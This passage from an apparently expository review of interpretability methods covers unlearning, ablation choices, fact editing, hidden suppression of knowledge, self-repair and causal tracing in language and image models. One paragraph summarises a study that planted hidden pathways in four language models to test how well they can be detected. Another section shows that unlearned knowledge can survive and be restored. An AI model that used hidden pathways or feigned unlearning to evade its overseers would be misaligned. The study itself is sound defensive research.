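The experiment doesn't prove that entanglement alone caused the difference. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that changing the training procedure may have changed other properties of the models too. One likely candidate is localization, since masking also concentrates biology in a few reserved weights, which might by itself make the knowledge easier to remove. Another experiment could test this by concentrating biology in a few weights while keeping its representations close to those of other topics. The researchers also trained only one model at each level of masking, so the five repeated runs measure how much the unlearning varied, but not how much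 a second model trained in the same way would have differed.

In RippleBench, by contrast, the ELM unlearning method produced almost the same damage curves on several ordinary models, perhaps because ordinary models are all about equally entangled. Their developers train them on similar text and don't deliberately separate biology from other subjects, whereas Wybitul and colleagues created differences that normal training might never produce. Also, one of the RippleBench models, Zephyr-7B, is a fine-tuned version of another, Mistral-7B. Measuring entanglement in the RippleBench models would test whether they are in fact about equally entangled.

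Entanglement can also vary between topics within one model. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) studied unlearning in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. With one method, erasing "dog" (measured entanglement 0.89) did much more damage to related concepts than erasing "castle" (0.27). A researcher can test whether sharing explains the damage by measuring the overlap between the target and several other abilities before intervening, then checking whether the abilities with the most overlap are damaged most.

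### Zero, mean and resample ablation

An intervention at the right site can still do damage by creating activations that the model never normally produces. In the simplest case, an ablation does this through the value it substitutes for the original activation.

Suppose that one attention head outputs 9 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 11 when it is plural. A later component subtracts 10 from this value and uses the result to choose between "is" and "are". Another component, which every ability needs, works normally while the value is above 5. Below that, it suffers a disruption equal to 5 minus the value. Here is what different ablations do to a sentence with a singular subject:

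| Ablation | Value of the head | Signal for "are" | Disruption to other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | 5 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample, from a plural sentence | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Resample, from another singular sentence | 9 | −1 | 0 |

The head's output varies only with whether the subject is singular or plural, but zeroing that output disrupts everything because the rest of the network depends on it being around 10. Zeroing also makes the signal for "is" ten times stronger than normal, so it doesn't remove the information. Mean ablation removes the information without damage. Resampling replaces it with information from another sentence, which sometimes changes nothing, so its effect has to be averaged over many samples.

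Mean ablation also has a weakness, because it sets the value to 10, which no sentence in the example produces. If another component reacted to values between 9.5 and 10.5, mean ablation would activate it, but resampling would not.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that the outcome also depends on the metric and on the reference distribution, which is the set of examples used to compute the average or draw the samples. The average in the table comes from an equal mix of singular and plural sentences. If it came from singular sentences alone, it would be 9, and the ablation would have no effect on this sentence.

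Any damaging ablation is therefore worth repeating with a different replacement value. If most of the damage disappears and the target effect remains, the first replacement value caused that damage. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their experiments with mean ablation, so zeroing was probably not the main reason their circuits lacked selectivity.

### When natural values form an unnatural combination

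Resampling guarantees only that each replacement is natural by itself, so the combined activation can still be unnatural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's normal activations fill the circle of radius 1 around the origin. Then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 from the origin and outside the circle. They also found unnatural activations in practice with three common kinds of intervention, including reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder.

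Unnatural activations don't always do harm. If an intervention adds an unnatural part v to an activation h, and the next layer multiplies the result by a matrix W, the layer's output stays the same when Wv = 0, because W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues call such changes harmless, and use "pernicious" for changes that activate pathways the model doesn't normally use.

A common precaution is to check that the changed activations still resemble normal ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for steering and two other interventions on Gemma 3. The changed activations differed in length from the originals by at most 10% and stayed within the normal range. Their cosine similarity to the originals was above 0.99, but 95% of normal pairs had a similarity of at least 0.997, so the changes in direction may still have been unusually large. A comparison of token positions gave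 better evidence. The interventions disturbed activations by similar amounts at several positions but had the expected effect at only one, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain the effect.

Distance from normal activations is a poor guide to harm. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but some interventions activated them. The researchers then tried to detect which interventions had succeeded only because of a planted pathway. They scored each detection method by how often it ranked such an intervention above a genuine success, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Two measures of distance at the intervention site never scored above 0.62. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", they scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means that the misleading interventions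 were usually closer to normal activations than the genuine ones.

A test applied later in the network worked better. Liu and Chen made the intervention, then forced every later MLP neuron to stay within the range it has on normal prompts with the same answer. If this shrank the intervention's effect, the effect had depended on abnormal activity. The test scored at least 0.82 when the planted pathways pushed single neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, it scored much lower on the three larger models, at 0.39 to 0.70.

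The same technique could help explain side effects, although Liu and Chen didn't use it for that. Suppose ablating the addition heads damages French. If the damage disappears when later neurons are held within their normal range for French text, abnormal activity probably caused it. If the damage remains, shared parts become a more likely cause, but an abnormal combination of normal values could still be responsible. Researchers should first apply the same limits to the unchanged model, in case the limits themselves damage French.

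### Finding the horse and spoiling the picture

In image generation, a crude method can spoil an intervention even when the researchers have located the concept well. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) studied methods that erase objects such as horses from Stable Diffusion's output. The methods use a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active when a horse is present. These features showed which patches of the image contained the horse. To remove the horse, the methods then multiply the features by a negative number.

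At a typical strength, the erasure method SAeUron pushed 27.6% of activation values outside their original range. A vision model found visible defects in 57% of the resulting images, compared with 2% when nothing was erased.

Cassano and colleagues kept the same detector but changed what happened next. They replaced the activations of each horse patch, and of the patches next to it, with activations from a randomly chosen patch elsewhere in the same image:

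| Result with SAeUron's detector | Negative multiplier | Patch replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Target object successfully erased | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| Other objects still recognizable | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Artistic styles still recognizable | 74.1% | 86.6% |
| Images with visible defects | 57.0% | 16.3% |

The two methods had nearly equal effects on the target, so the damage they did can be compared. Most of the visible defects came from the negative multiplier, not from choosing the wrong patches. Replacement was somewhat worse for other objects and barely helped with dogs or humans, so changing the method fixed only some of the damage.

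The experiment also shows that a site can be too narrow. When the researchers replaced only the detected patches and left their neighbours alone, the method erased the target only 49.1% of the time. Anyone judging by side effects alone would still have preferred this version, because 98.0% of artistic styles stayed recognizable.

The detector found where the horse was in the image, not the weights and steps the model uses to draw horses. Knowing where information appears doesn't guarantee that changing it there will work without side effects.

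### Changes that are too large or accumulate

Damage often depends on the size of a change as well as its location. This is easy to see on a trade-off curve. If a weaker setting keeps nearly all of the target effect and removes most of the damage, the original setting was too strong.

Small changes can also add up. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested four editing methods on three models in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* and found that edits could impair general abilities such as reasoning and question answering. They attributed this to excessive changes in the weights, which made the models overfit to the edited facts.

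Changes from repeated edits can accumulate quickly. Suppose each edit changes a weight matrix by 1% of its original size. If 1,000 edits point in unrelated directions, the total change is about 0.01 × √1,000, or 32% of the original size. If they all point in the same direction, the total is 0.01 × 1,000, or ten times the original size. Real edits probably fall in between, since edits made by the same method at the same layer may have much in common.

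In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Akshat Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that the edited matrix grew disproportionately large as edits accumulated. This gave the edited layers more influence over the model's output, because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. If 30 layers contribute equally and one grows to 30 times its original size, that layer supplies about half of the total. When the team stopped the optimization of each edit early and limited the growth of the matrix, they could make 10,000 edits in a row without losing performance on other tasks.

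One way to test for accumulation is to apply each edit to a fresh copy of the model and compare the damage with that from making all the edits in one copy. If single edits are nearly harmless but the sequence is not, the damage comes from accumulation or interactions between edits, and is therefore weak evidence about whether any one edit was in the right place. Measuring the damage after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 edits also shows whether it grew gradually or came from one bad edit.

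### Choosing the next test

More than one explanation may be true. For example, an ablation can target a shared layer and also replace its output with an unnatural value. A reasonable first step is to vary the intervention's strength and the replacement value, because these tests are easy to run and don't require a new theory of the mechanism.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Next test |
|---|---|---|
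| The site is too broad | Some pieces of the site produce the target effect and others produce most of the damage | Split the site and intervene on each piece |
| The site is wrong | No piece produces the target effect without the damage, but another site does | Apply the same method at other sites |
| Other abilities use the same parts | Damage is greatest in abilities that overlap most with the target, and remains after a change of replacement value | Measure the overlap first and predict which abilities will suffer, then try a finer intervention at the same site |
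| The activations are unnatural | Damage changes greatly with the replacement value or method, although the site is the same | Try mean and resample ablation, or keep later neurons within their normal range |
| The change is too large | Damage rises steeply with strength while the target effect levels off | Draw a trade-off curve |
| Changes have accumulated | Single edits do little damage, but a long sequence does a lot | Apply each edit to a fresh copy, and track the size of the total weight change |

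## When side effects are small: how a clean intervention can miss the mechanism

An intervention can change the target behaviour and leave nearly everything else alone even if it misses the mechanism. The method may preserve the model's behaviour on the same data that the researcher later uses to check for side effects. It may block an answer after the model has computed it. Other parts of the network may compensate for the damage, or the affected part may happen to matter for only one of the behaviours tested.

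### Methods that protect the test data

Many unlearning methods explicitly train the model not to change on the retain set. In a survey of these methods, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write the usual objective as

total loss = forgetting loss + λ × retaining loss

Training lowers the sum of a forgetting loss and a retaining loss, with λ setting the balance between them. The forgetting loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retaining loss rises as the model changes on the retain set. One common retaining loss is the KL divergence between the original and the changed model, which is also a standard measure of side effects. A researcher who trains a model this way and then finds low KL on similar text has mostly confirmed that the training worked, because the objective would have pushed KL down whichever layers they chose to change.

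The AlphaEdit editor goes further and guarantees zero damage to protected facts, at least in theory. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, treat the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory. Its input is a key k, a list of numbers that encodes a subject and a relation, such as the Eiffel Tower's location. Its output is a value v = Wk, which encodes the object, such as Paris. The guarantee follows in four steps:

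1. Put the keys of all the facts to preserve side by side as the columns of a matrix K₀. The layer's outputs for these facts are V₀ = WK₀.
2. An edit adds a matrix Δ to W, so the outputs become (W + Δ)K₀ = V₀ + ΔK₀. They stay the same exactly when ΔK₀ = 0.
3. Find the directions that no preserved key uses, known as the null space. These are the eigenvectors u of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalue zero. For each one, ‖K₀ᵀu‖² = uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = 0, so u is at right angles to every preserved key. Put these eigenvectors (at unit length and at right angles to each other) in the columns of a matrix Û, and let P = ÛÛᵀ. Then PK₀ = 0.
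4. Replace Δ with ΔP. The outputs are now (W + ΔP)K₀ = V₀ + ΔPK₀ = V₀.

The method can then use whichever Δ best installs the new fact. None of these steps depends on where the model stores that fact, so they work for any W and any Δ, even at a layer that has nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower. The only requirement is that the preserved keys come from the layer and token positions that the edit affects.

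Suppose a layer takes keys of two numbers, gives a single output, and has weights W = (2, 5). The preserved keys are (1, 0) and (3, 0), with outputs 2 and 6. The fact to edit has the key (1, 1) and the output 7, and the researcher wants 10. The projection allows changes only to the second weight, so the edit changes W to (2, 8). The edited fact now gives 10, and the preserved outputs are still 2 and 6. But the output for an unprotected fact with the key (0, 1) changes from 5 to 8.

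Low damage to protected facts is therefore no evidence about the site, but damage to unprotected facts might be. Many facts are unprotected because Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They also treat eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero, since eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so even the preserved outputs can change a little. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, the neighbourhood score on CounterFact had fallen from 89.5% to 67.9%. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and got 69.0%. When they continued to 5,000 edits, the scores for edited and neighbouring facts were both about 49%, close to chance.

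To find out whether the protection explains a clean result, a researcher can make the same protected edit at several layers, including unlikely ones, and measure damage only on facts from a different source than the protected facts. If every layer looks equally clean, the method is probably responsible. Repeating the comparison with λ set to zero also helps for methods with a retaining loss.

### Answers that the model still works out

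A model can stop giving an answer without losing the knowledge behind it. Ren and colleagues separate unlearning methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that aim only to suppress it, for example by training the model to reply "I don't know". They also cite recent findings that many methods meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it. Suppression can be very selective, because it only has to block certain answers and can leave whatever produces them unchanged.

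Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, compared suppression with removal in small networks whose workings they knew exactly. Each network compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs all 16 from them. The team made features A and B share one line, pointing in opposite directions. To stop the networks from reconstructing B, they either removed B's direction from the four numbers (removal) or left those numbers alone and trained the output weights and bias to keep B's output near zero (suppression).

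To measure whether a network could still detect B, they used AUROC, which is the chance that an input with B gets a higher B output than an input without it. A score of 0.5 means guessing. These are the averages for 30 networks:

| Intervention | AUROC for B | Error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Remove B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| Suppress B's output | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

The two interventions had practically the same effect on the target. Removal more than doubled the error on A, because A used the same line, while suppression left that error unchanged. Anyone who chose between them by side effects would choose suppression, even though it left B in the network.

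B's signal was still there, but below a threshold. In these networks, an output is the sum of a score and a bias, or zero if that sum is negative. Suppose the score is 0.6 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent. With a bias of −0.8, the output is zero in both cases. With a bias of −0.2, it is 0.4 when B is present and zero when it is absent. In a larger set of 100 networks, Samanta and colleagues reset only this bias to an earlier value, and AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.815. Because the bias is the same for every input, it can't indicate which inputs contain B, so that information must have survived in the network.

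The recovery was only partial, as the networks detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. A rise in B's output does not by itself show recovery. When the team replaced the hidden score with its absolute value, B's output rose more for inputs with only A than for inputs that contained B, and AUROC was 0.159. A recovery test therefore needs inputs without the target as well as inputs with it.

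Suppression spared A partly because the team froze the shared representation and each output had its own weights. When they let the representation change at the same rate as the output weights, B's contribution shrank to about 1% of its original size and resetting the bias no longer helped. Even then, a more flexible detector trained on the four numbers could still find B, with an AUROC of 0.722, so a failed attempt at restoration does not prove deletion.

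### A restoration test on image classifiers

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, looked for suppression in a much larger network. They fine-tuned a broadly pretrained image model to recognize ten classes, then used 12 unlearning methods to make it forget one of them, birds. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features active mainly for birds. Ablating these features in the original model lowered its accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and hardly affected the other classes.

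They then showed each bird picture to both the original and the unlearned model. In the unlearned model, they set each of the 20 features to

unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

and ran the remaining layers. If the model recognized birds again, they concluded that the unlearning method had only suppressed the class. Here are four of the methods, with restoration at layer 10:

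| Method | Accuracy on birds after unlearning | Accuracy after restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the original pretrained model without birds | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| RandomLabel, which trains the model on wrong labels for birds | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| SSD, which weakens selected weights | 1.3% | 48.3% |
| EU-K, which resets some layers | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the 12 methods suppress knowledge and that EU-K deletes it. The results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If a feature has the value 5 in the original model and 4 in the unlearned one, the restoration formula sets it to 14, nearly three times the original. This also inserts information about the particular picture, which resetting a bias would not do. High accuracy after restoration shows that the later layers can still turn strong bird features into the answer "bird", but not that the unlearned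 model still computes those features itself.

The formula can also fail to detect perfect suppression. If the bird features are fully intact, the difference in brackets is zero, so the formula changes nothing and accuracy stays at zero. This could explain the result for EU-K, if the layers it reset all came after the ones Jang and colleagues tested.

Jang and colleagues instead attribute the retraining result to the model's earlier training on a huge collection of images, which gave it robust features for recognizing birds. The test may therefore detect a general ability to represent birds rather than anything the model learned from the forget set.

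The clearest sign that knowledge was suppressed is that it returns after a change that carries no information about the answer, such as the bias in the small networks. If the change is informative, like the one Jang and colleagues made, the same change must also be tested on a model that never had the knowledge. If that model then performs just as well, the change supplied the knowledge.

### Backup parts

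A researcher can also ablate the right component and see little change, because other components compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this by ablating the attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. They compared a layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, with its total effect, which is how far that score falls when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond.

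The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation could also have disrupted later layers and made it larger. Compensation was strongest when a middle layer was ablated, with later layers making up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablating a layer that adds 3 points to the score for "Paris" would lower the score by only 0.9. Some of the compensation came from later attention layers, which added more than usual. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer and lowered it less after the ablation.

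*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found this self-repair in several families of models when single attention heads were ablated on ordinary text. The amount varied widely across tokens. On some tokens it was larger than the head's own contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. The paper attributes possibly 30% of the self-repair to normalization, which scales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its answer. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, and the scaling then amplifies what remains.

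Self-repair can hide an important component's role, so that ablating it produces neither a target effect nor side effects. It can also make a shared component look specialized. Suppose a head helps with both addition and French, but other components can take over only its role in French. Ablating the head will then harm only addition, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the head does nothing else.

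*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from GPT-2 Small, on the kind of names task that Merullo and colleagues used. The right answer is Mary and the wrong one is John. Three heads do much of the copying of the right name, but ablating all three lowered Mary's lead over John by only 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. Meanwhile, the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

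Two further experiments revealed the compensation. Ablating the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The team also ablated the main heads while freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that the backups couldn't respond. This removed another 0.57 of Mary's lead.

Researchers usually don't know in advance which parts are backups. Gong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of ablating each remaining head, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time. The figure fell to about 40% when they replaced the main heads with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups were responding to the loss of the main heads in particular. Freezing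 the eight top-ranked heads reduced Mary's lead by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied widely.

It is less clear whether backups really wait in reserve. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are already at work in the intact model, often pushing against the component that the researcher later ablates. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the judgement. The team varied the signal in these core neurons, from its normal value (λ = 1) through no signal (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They found that the contribution of most later parts followed a nearly straight line:

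contribution = a + γλ

A part with a = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 when λ is 1, so it opposes the correct answer. When the signal is gone (λ = 0), it contributes +1. In an ordinary ablation experiment, this would look like a backup switching on, even though the part follows the same rule in both cases. Of the 81 later parts the team tested, 68 changed reliably with the signal, and 52 of those had a negative γ.

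The evidence covers mainly one kind of question, although seven heads in GPT-2 Small's name task behaved the same way. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the known backups already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, so as a group they were already partly active. On either account, ablating one component and measuring only the final output will underestimate what that component does. If an ablation that seems harmless becomes harmful when later parts are frozen at their normal values, self-repair was hiding its effect.

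### The Donkey Kong transistor

Removing a component can affect only one of the tested behaviours even if the component has no function specific to that behaviour. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a simple chip from the 1970s, running three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 stopped none. Of the few hundred others, some stopped only one game when removed.

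The chip's transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, so none of them is specific to Donkey Kong. But if Donkey Kong happens to be the only one of the three games that needs a certain circuit, disabling a transistor in that circuit stops only Donkey Kong. The usual reasoning would then wrongly conclude that the transistor is specific to that game.

Testing more behaviours makes this mistake less likely. Say that a third of all games need a certain circuit, independently of one another. With three games, the chance that exactly one needs it is

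3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² ≈ 44%

With 20 games, the chance is 20 × (1/3) × (2/3)¹⁹, or about 0.3%. Many side-effect tests on language models use only a few benchmarks, so they are closer to the case with three games. Merullo and colleagues found attention heads that were used in both the names task and the colours task. Anyone who tested only the names task would have thought those heads were specific to names.

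The new tests should include behaviours that might need the same operation for a different purpose. If the component seems to do addition, for example, they could include working out dates or counting letters.

Finding a second component with the opposite pattern doesn't solve the problem. In *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut explained why his reading network could lose mainly abstract words after one kind of damage and mainly concrete words after another. The feedforward connections produced a rough version of a word's meaning, and the recurrent connections cleaned it up. Concrete words had more features of meaning in this network, so reading them depended more on the cleanup and was impaired more when it failed.

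A researcher could detect this by looking at individual words. If the recurrent connections were a module for concrete words, damaging them should spare the reading of an abstract word with unusually many features. If they clean up meanings, the damage should impair the reading of that word much as it does for a concrete one.

### Dormant pathways

Interventions on a single direction in a model's activations can go wrong in a more surprising way, by creating a route to the answer that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this happens with activation patching, which copies part of the model's activation on one prompt into its run on another. To patch a direction v (of length 1) from prompt A into prompt B, a researcher computes

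new activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B) v

where p_A and p_B are the strengths of the two activations along v. If the model then gives A's answer, v seems to carry the information that distinguishes the prompts.

An example with two numbers shows how this can mislead. Suppose the first number differs between the prompts, but no later layer reads it. The second number is always zero on normal prompts, but later layers would change their answer if it weren't. The activations are (1, 0) on A and (−1, 0) on B. Now patch along the diagonal, v = (1/√2, 1/√2):

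- p_A = 1/√2 and p_B = −1/√2, so p_A − p_B = √2.
- The patch adds √2 × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (1, 1).
- The new activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second number changes from 0 to 1, which changes the model's answer. The patch has activated a pathway that was dormant on both prompts, using a difference between them that normally has no effect on the answer. The patch can also be very selective, because it does nothing when the two prompts have the same strength along v.

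Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2 Small's name task, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. They also showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit, the kind of weight change that ROME makes. Such an edit changes a layer's output only for inputs that overlap with a chosen key, so it can be precise even at a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain earlier findings that edits work about equally well whether or not the fact seems to be stored in the edited layer.

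Ahmad and colleagues note that this interpretation is contested. In a published reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it would also rule out explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. Wu and colleagues attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues also mention another reading, in which the layer contains two real pathways that normally cancel out and the patch disturbs only one. The algebra still holds, so a dormant pathway is always possible, but it is unclear how often researchers encounter one.

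We can check for a dormant pathway by removing from v the part that the next weight matrix maps to zero, then patching along the rest. In the example, this leaves the direction (0, 1). Both prompts have a strength of zero along it, so the patch adds nothing and its effect disappears. If the direction had carried information that the model normally uses, the effect would have survived.

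## Comparing the chosen site with random sites

A researcher can measure how rare low side effects are at wrong sites by applying the same intervention to many random sites of the same size. For example, steering 16 chosen attention heads might make a model more truthful with little damage. If steering 16 random heads usually does the same, the result is no reason to think the chosen heads produce truthfulness.

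### Running the control

The random sites should differ from the chosen one only in which components they contain:

1. Count the chosen components in each layer. For each random site, draw the same number of components of the same type from the same layers, leaving out the chosen ones.
2. Optimize the intervention separately at every site, with the same training examples and the same amount of search over settings such as the learning rate.
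3. Vary the strength at every site and draw a trade-off curve for each.
4. Compare the damage at the same target effect. A random site that never reaches this target effect counts as worse than the chosen one.
5. Rank the chosen site among the random ones.

The rank gives a p-value:

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

The p-value is (b + 1)/(R + 1), where R is the number of random sites and b is the number that do at least as well as the chosen site. If 4 of 99 random sites match or beat the chosen one, p is 5/100, or 0.05. With 20 random sites, p can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048. Optimizing at every site takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to start with about ten. If three of them match or beat the chosen site, the chosen site is unremarkable and there is little point in running more.

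Comparing the chosen site with a single random site is not enough, because random sites can vary widely in their effects. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They selected 12 sets of 100 attention heads that attend to the relevant part of an image, then forced each set to attend to one picture in a grid of four. They scored each set by how much more likely the correct answer became when the heads attended to the correct picture rather than a wrong one. Random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 chosen sets clearly stood out from the 20 random sets it was compared with. Two earlier studies of such heads had each used only one random set, so almost any choice of heads could have looked special or useless depending on which random set was drawn.

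That result came from a very strong intervention, which left the heads almost unable to attend to anything except the selected picture. In a small pilot with a much weaker intervention, two of the chosen sets scored 0.87 and 0.79, while their random sets averaged −0.10 and 0.20. This evidence is tentative, with only five random sets for each chosen set, but it is a good reason to compare whole curves across strengths, since a test at one strength could have hidden a real difference.

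### How causal tracing works

Researchers who edit facts often choose the layer by causal tracing, a method that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced together with the ROME editor. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works like this:

1. Run the model normally and save its activations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" as it enters the model. The probability falls to 0.001.
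3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the saved outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token. If "Seattle" becomes more likely, those layers carried information about the answer.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.400, for example, their tracing effect would be 0.399/0.922, or about 43%.

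ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, a choice based on tracing effects averaged over many facts. But the effects for single facts often peak at other layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether an edit works better at the layers where tracing locates the fact being edited.

They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J knew, and edited each one at nine of the model's 28 layers. Sweeping over layers serves the same purpose as choosing them at random, because most of the edits were at layers that tracing would not have chosen. They compared ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning with a limit on the weight changes, one for a single layer and one for five adjacent layers.

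### What predicted a successful edit

The main measure was the rewrite score, the increase in the new answer's probability after the edit as a share of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, ROME's rewrite score was slightly lower for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict the score of each edit. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

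Those two numbers make the case against tracing look stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so nearly all the variance came from its failure at that one layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. The stronger evidence comes from four other editing problems, designed to bring editing closer to tracing. The layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average across all the problems and methods, which left much more for tracing to explain.

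The table shows the most explained variance that tracing added with any of the four methods, in percentage points. The example fact is that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Rewrite score | Paraphrase score | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave to the noisy prompt | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
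| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely on the noisy prompt | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Tracing added at most 3.2 points. It helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy prompts as tracing and has little practical use. The results were similar with the smaller GPT-2 XL, with questions from zsRE, and with a different localization method that sets activations to zero. They also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so they can't be explained simply by every layer storing a bit of every fact.

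### Whether the result holds for side effects

Of the three scores, only the neighbourhood score measures side effects. It shows whether an edit also made the new answer more likely for similar subjects, such as Marseille after an edit about Paris. Tracing added at most 2.0 points for this score and at most 1.7 for the average of all three. Knowing where tracing located a fact therefore barely helped to predict which edits would damage neighbouring facts.

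The layer was also a poor predictor of this damage. For error injection with ROME, it explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score but only 1.1% of the variance in the neighbourhood score. It explained 29.9% of the variance in the neighbourhood score for fact forcing with ROME, and at most 5.4% for every other combination of problem and method. So in most cases differences between layers were small compared with differences between facts. Someone who edited a fact at one layer and found its neighbours intact would learn very little about whether that was the right layer.

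These neighbourhood prompts never mention the subject of the edit, so they can miss the damage that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found by adding the new fact to the prompt. Hase and colleagues tested for one kind of damage involving the subject. They had the unedited model write short descriptions of each subject, then measured how much the edit raised the model's perplexity on those descriptions. By this measure, edits at later layers generally did less damage, while edits at earlier layers did better on most of the other scores. The layer where edits seem to have the fewest side effects can therefore depend on which side effects a researcher measures.

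Another possible explanation is that causal tracing is unreliable for single facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes tracing the Eiffel Tower's location with three differently worded prompts and getting layers 12, 16 and 20. A measurement that changes this much with the wording couldn't predict edit success well, even if editing the right layer mattered a great deal.

Tracing does better at a coarser scale. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, where tracing also located the facts. The best layers only partly matched the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits directly. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and words with larger tracing effects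 gave better and more specific edits. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because it compares a few sites rather than making a prediction for each fact. Tracing may be a reasonable way to pick a token and a rough range of layers, but a poor way to pick the layer for a particular fact.

### Truthfulness and 16 attention heads

A sweep over layers does not show whether a site chosen by a better method would have passed. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested a case where the chosen site at first easily passed a random-site control.

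They started from inference-time intervention (ITI), a published method for making a model more truthful. The model was Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, or 1,024 heads in total. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. ITI has three steps:

1. For each head, train a simple classifier (a probe) to tell from the head's activations whether an answer is true or false.
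2. Choose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. In each of those heads, subtract the average activation for false answers from the average for true ones, and add a multiple of the resulting direction while the model writes.

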